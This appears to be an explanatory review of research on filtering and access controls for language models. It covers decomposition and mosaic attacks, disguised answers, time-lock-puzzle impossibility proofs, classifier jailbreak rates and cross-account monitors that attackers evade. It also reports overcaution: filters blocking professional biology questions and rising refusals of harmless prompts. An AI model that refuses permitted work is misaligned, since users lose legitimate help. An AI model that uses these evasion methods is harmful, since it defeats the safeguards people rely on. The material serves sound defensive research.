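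An attacker who can fine-tune the model might try to restore the removed knowledge. Roland and colleagues simulated this with 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens (word fragments). GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, and much better than a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. The researchers describe this attacker as limited and expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. They used the same 512 passages for every model size, so the attack shrank relative to the training data as models grew, which helps explain why larger models resisted it better.

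If the separation holds, it answers the encoding argument more directly than a filter can, since a model cannot encode information it lacks. The provider also does not need to recognise dangerous requests, because the user's account determines which modules are on. Wybitul, who helped develop gradient routing, proposed a related design in which the credential check is triggered when a module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would lose the knowledge inside it.

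But some knowledge may be impossible to separate, because legitimate and harmful work in a field can depend on the same basics. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they have not tested the method on models as large as those leading companies sell.

### Vetted access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that Anthropic wanted defenders to use this ability before attackers had something similar. The organisations were eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)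 announced the addition of about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic justified the programme by what the model could do, and there is no evidence that the work of Glukhov and colleagues influenced it.

Anthropic then began offering the same model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to the public and has filters that block or limit help with risky cybersecurity and biology work, while Claude Mythos is for vetted users. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the version released in November 2026, confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public version therefore still contains the dangerous knowledge, and only the filters keep users from getting it.

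In June, both versions were suspended after a filter failed on Fable 5, the public one, so vetted users lost access to Mythos 5 too. The news site DIGIT reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 26 June, the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.

Security professionals can now apply for access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since October.

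| Tier | Main users | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams and independent researchers | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Teams that test defences by attacking them | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Red-team applicants must also supply evidence of their work, such as an industry accreditation or a recent test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. As in Wybitul's framework, riskier knowledge requires stricter checks, but approval only loosens the filters and doesn't remove them at any tier. Some uses, such as extortion, stay forbidden to everyone, and Anthropic warns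 that the filters may still block work it has approved.

OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Escape, a security company that joined both programmes, says they address the same problem, which is that a request to find a flaw and prove it is exploitable looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

For the general public, Anthropic relies on filters instead of vetting. When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic said it would need better safeguards for detecting and blocking the most dangerous outputs before people could safely use models of this class at scale.

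### Objections to checking identity

A verified account is worth stealing, and its owner might share it. Anthropic's rules address this with logins that resist phishing and access keys that expire within a week. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will stop accepting such keys. If an organisation in one of the upper tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose access. The kind of monitoring Shah and colleagues describe might catch a stolen account if its use suddenly changes. These measures make theft harder, but a thief who behaves like the owner could still go unnoticed.

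Malicious insiders are harder to stop because they pass every identity check. Organisations in the upper two tiers must attest that they run background checks, and red teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. Anthropic also keeps records of use and can withdraw access. Limits on user numbers mean an organisation has to trust fewer people. But the text of a test and an attack can look identical, so Anthropic largely depends on the organisation to know which one its employee is doing.

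Those records create a privacy problem. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests risks surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear policies and logging tools that protect privacy. The consultancy Forrester warned that Anthropic's compulsory 30-day storage of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic puts safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and it exempts some organisations from storage in the meantime. The privacy problem will probably remain, because investigators have little use for a record that hides who asked for what.

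Requiring credentials also excludes capable people who lack them. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval to researchers whose countries issue no suitable certificate. Anthropic lets small testing firms without a recognised accreditation submit other evidence, such as client references and the qualifications of at least two testers, but an independent researcher cannot get above the lowest tier. Biologists had to wait longer for access than security teams. At one stage, Fable blocked professional biology questions, so Anthropic limited biologists to less capable models. They can now apply for Mythos through a separate programme.

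Some harmful projects need only common knowledge, a problem Wybitul does not fully solve. If harmless work needs every piece of that knowledge too, the provider must either demand credentials for ordinary questions or answer them without credentials. Switching off modules does not help either, because common knowledge is in the model's core. A provider could look for suspicious combinations of requests in a user's history, but it would again have to judge intent from text.

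A provider cannot control a model that anyone can download. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models could delete the dual-use modules before release, but every developer of a capable model would have to cooperate, and determined users could retrain the model with more data than the researchers tried. Restricting one company's model also achieves less when other models can do the same work. According to DIGIT, Anthropic noted that several other models could find the vulnerability at issue in June, including Kimi K2.7, part of a Chinese family of open-weight models. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not deploy them safely. Restricting access can still give defenders time to repair their software before that happens.

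## How jailbreak research has used and tested the argument

The 2023 paper left open how often mosaic prompting gives an attacker anything useful. Four of its five authors returned to the question with Ziwen Han in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two kinds of attacker by what they want. A security adversary wants to force the model to produce a forbidden output, as in jailbreaks and prompt injection, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to learn a forbidden answer and will work it out from any outputs that help, including ones that a filter is right to permit, so even a filter that stopped every jailbreak would not stop this attacker.

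The labels are a little odd, since the 2023 paper had called censorship a security problem. In the sequel, "security" covers only the threat that existing defences target, and Glukhov and colleagues draw on privacy research to address the other. Organisations used to anonymise data by removing names, but researchers could still identify people by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy improved on this by adding noise to published results, which limits what anyone can learn about a single person. Glukhov and colleagues want a similar limit on what a model's answers reveal about a forbidden subject.

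### Measuring what an attacker learns

Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before questioning the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

An attacker who starts by guessing among four options has *p*₀ = 0.25. If the model's answers raise this to *p*₁ = 0.75, the leakage is 0.75 × log 3, or about 0.82 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Multiplying by *p*₁ keeps the measure from exaggerating small dangers. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, but the leakage is about 0.02 nats in the first case and 1.98 in the second.

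The researchers tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They kept biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, flagged as unsafe, and used the same filter on the inputs and outputs of the model under attack. Two small models served as attackers, using either a decomposition attack or a standard automated jailbreak.

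| Attacking model | Subject | Mean leakage, decomposition | Mean leakage, jailbreak | *p*-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition leaked more information than the jailbreak in all four comparisons and triggered the filter less often, although chance could easily explain Mistral's chemistry result. However, the test design favoured decomposition, because the jailbreak had to get an answer to the forbidden question itself, and the researchers had picked questions that the same filter flagged. Choosing the right option on a test also requires far less than making a weapon. The experiment does weaken one objection to the 2023 argument, that the user must already know how the parts fit together,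 because here a small model generated the sub-questions.

### The price of a guarantee

Glukhov and colleagues also propose a defence that does give a guarantee. It adapts randomised response, a survey technique that protects respondents' privacy by adding randomness to their answers. The provider sets a limit on the expected leakage from one answer and works out the most that any answer could leak. It then releases each answer with a probability equal to the limit divided by that worst case, and otherwise sends an empty reply. With a limit of 0.1 and a worst case of 0.5, users get only 20% of answers, whether they are vaccine researchers or attackers.

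The limits also add up over several answers. Ten answers at 0.1 each can leak 1.0 in total, or more if the answers depend on one another. To keep the total at 0.1, the provider would have to lower the limit for each answer to 0.01 and release only 2% of the answers.

Few people would use a product that withheld 98% of its answers, so the defence is practical only for a narrow range of topics. The provider would also need to know the worst case over every possible question and attacker, and how many questions one attacker can ask. Someone with enough accounts can ask as many as they like, so the defence depends on knowing who the users are.

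A further theorem covers every possible defence that keeps leakage below a limit. Under any of them, an ordinary user can learn a lot only if the useful knowledge differs from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers would make an attacker more confident of something harmless.

### Later impossibility proofs

The encoding argument of 2023 needs a user who knows a code that the filter lacks. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this shared secret with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle consists of a number *r* and a number *n* that is the product of two large primes. The solution is the remainder when *r* to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Whoever made the puzzle can use the primes as a shortcut. Anyone else has to start with *r* and square *t* times in a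 row, and extra processors do not speed this up.

Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes time to solve and hide it in an innocent-looking message. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the request. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, an input filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one. They prove a similar result for output filters, which fail even when they run longer than the model, provided that discovering the harm takes longer still.

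This fills a gap in the 2023 proof, because the hidden messages look like ordinary ones, unlike most enciphered text. But the new proof depends on a model specially built to find and solve the puzzles. It shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but leaves open whether one could protect the models people actually use. In an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) admit that their model is "contrived and deliberately pathological". They argue that contrived flaws can still become real ones, as when a thief stole more than $60 million in 2016 through a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed theoretical.

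Ball and colleagues conclude that safe filtering requires both access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and his coauthors doubt that methods based on internal states can give guarantees. These positions are compatible, because proving that external filters are insufficient does not prove that internal ones would be enough.

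La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, study the mosaic argument as a game played over many turns. Suppose a request is useful in one conversation but supplies the last part of something harmful in another. A defender who sees only that request must treat both cases alike, and so cannot be both perfectly safe and useful. A defender who remembers only the last ten messages has the same problem, because the message that matters may have come earlier.

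A defender can keep a running record of the fragments already released, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman. They show that it may need 2ᵐ states to keep track of *m* fragments. For 20 fragments that is about a million states, but the record takes only 20 bits to store, one for each fragment. Working out whether the fragments add up to something harmful can take much more computation. The defender may have to check every combination if harm follows no pattern, but one check of the whole collection is enough if adding a fragment never makes a harmful collection safe.

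This positive result assumes that whenever a harmless user needs an answer, giving it is safe. That assumption fails when a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same questions in the same order. The watchman must also see the whole history, which an attacker can prevent by using separate accounts.

La Malfa and colleagues also trained models to resist these attacks. On a public test set, training cut the success rate of attacks on the open model Qwen3.6 from 15.4% to 7.3%. But it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 1.4% to 6.7%, so some of the improvement probably came from refusing more often in general. The researchers then had a model try to split about 40,000 harmful requests from the same source. A second model judged that 38.8% could be divided without losing the original intent, which suggests that many harmful requests, though perhaps not most, can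 be decomposed.

### How often filters fail in practice

The strongest argument for continuing to improve machine-learning defences is that none of these proofs gives a failure rate. Anthropic has tested such defences at length. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

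*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design that closely match the 2023 arguments. Attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and got the model to disguise its answers, sometimes so well that the answers made no sense without the request. The disguised answers are a practical example of the encoding problem for a filter that checks only outputs. Anthropic's solution was a classifier that checks the request and the answer together, much like the "global" filter that Glukhov and colleagues excluded from their strict theorem.

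To save computation, the researchers then added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final system, this first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
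| Request and answer read together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one such flaw in the final system, and it did not produce answers to all eight questions. At the earlier design's rate they would have found three or four, so luck may explain part of the difference. The refusal rate is stronger evidence. During a month of real traffic, the system flagged one query in 2,000, and some of those may have been harmful.

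Probes also qualify the conclusion that a filter needs resources comparable to the model's, because they reuse what the model has already computed and add almost no computation of their own.

Disguising answers has a drawback for attackers too, because it can make the model less accurate. Two attacks that disguise answers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. This supports the 2023 paper's caveat that models may make mistakes when they transform text. Opus 4 is now old, though, and newer models may lose less accuracy.

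Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside their bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier system without the probe. These jailbreaks work on most forbidden questions in a field, and finding them took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic says that US and British government testers also found universal jailbreaks, some of which split harmful text into harmless-looking parts, and that it used their findings to improve its filters.

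*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most attacks, but the overall figures understate how many got through. People can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after the model's launch.

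Anthropic also traded some usefulness for safety when it made Fable 5's filters more cautious than those of earlier models, accepting that they would block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August. In testing, biology questions sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often after the update. If the update gave up little safety, most of the earlier switches had been unnecessary, and filters could still improve a lot before reaching the theoretical trade-off. Anthropic describes classifiers as one of several safeguards, along with access controls, safety training and later review of conversations.

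### Monitors that compare requests

A classifier that reads one conversation cannot recognise a plan spread over several. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that decomposition attacks outperformed leading jailbreaks and often evaded even a monitor that compared separate conversations.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that decomposition helps attackers in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, a weaker model solved none alone but 37–40% when it could delegate parts to stronger agents that did not know the overall aim. They also cite a real campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence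 from separate sessions.

Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine a group once enough suspicion has built up. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

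The false alarms would still be a serious burden, at 14,700 interruptions per million harmless conversations. The monitor's advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a public service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts across accounts. Brown and colleagues nevertheless write that it "does not solve" distributed misuse.

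Newer evidence also supports checking more than one message. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that, with each of nine models, a monitor given the conversation so far detected decomposition better than one given only the latest message. The advantage was between 0.033 and 0.089 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test conversations were artificial, so the advantage may differ in size in real use.

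All these monitors need some sign that the requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, consider an attacker who leaves no such sign. If three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task, the provider sees the same requests whether the accounts belong to three strangers or to one attacker.

A monitor can usefully defend against an attacker who has only one attempt if harmless users keep returning under recognisable accounts, because the attacker's new accounts then stand out. If harmless users also arrive under new accounts, the monitor has to treat everyone alike. If it then blocks 1% of requests from new accounts at random, a four-part attack succeeds about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). Sun and colleagues prove that once attackers can retry and learn from refusals, their success rate approaches 100% against any monitor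 that may refuse only a small, fixed share of harmless requests.

They tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. A policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

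The test is deliberately hard on the defender, because the harmless requests match the attacker's and the attacker can always get new identities. Brown and colleagues' monitor works when attackers leave similar traces across accounts, but neither paper establishes how often real attackers avoid leaving them. Sun and colleagues recommend linking identities reliably, making new identities harder to get, or controlling how people use the answers. These measures resemble the access controls in the 2023 paper, but Sun and colleagues base their case on a specific threat model and a measured failure.

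### What later papers take from the work

Later researchers have cited Glukhov and colleagues more often for the problem they described than for their solution. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) cites the 2023 paper for the idea of rebuilding forbidden outputs from permitted ones, and as showing that semantic censorship of outputs is impossible. The second citation overstates the proofs, which show only that such censorship can't be guaranteed to work. Das and Fioretto cite the 2024 version for mosaic attacks and respond by building a better filter.

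Brown and colleagues and Sun and colleagues cite *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* for decomposition attacks. La Malfa and colleagues cite neither that paper nor the 2023 paper in which Glukhov and colleagues described "mosaic prompts". They attribute mosaic attacks to a 2025 paper by Andrii Balashov and colleagues. Most of this research does not build on the access-control proposal, with Wybitul's work the main exception.
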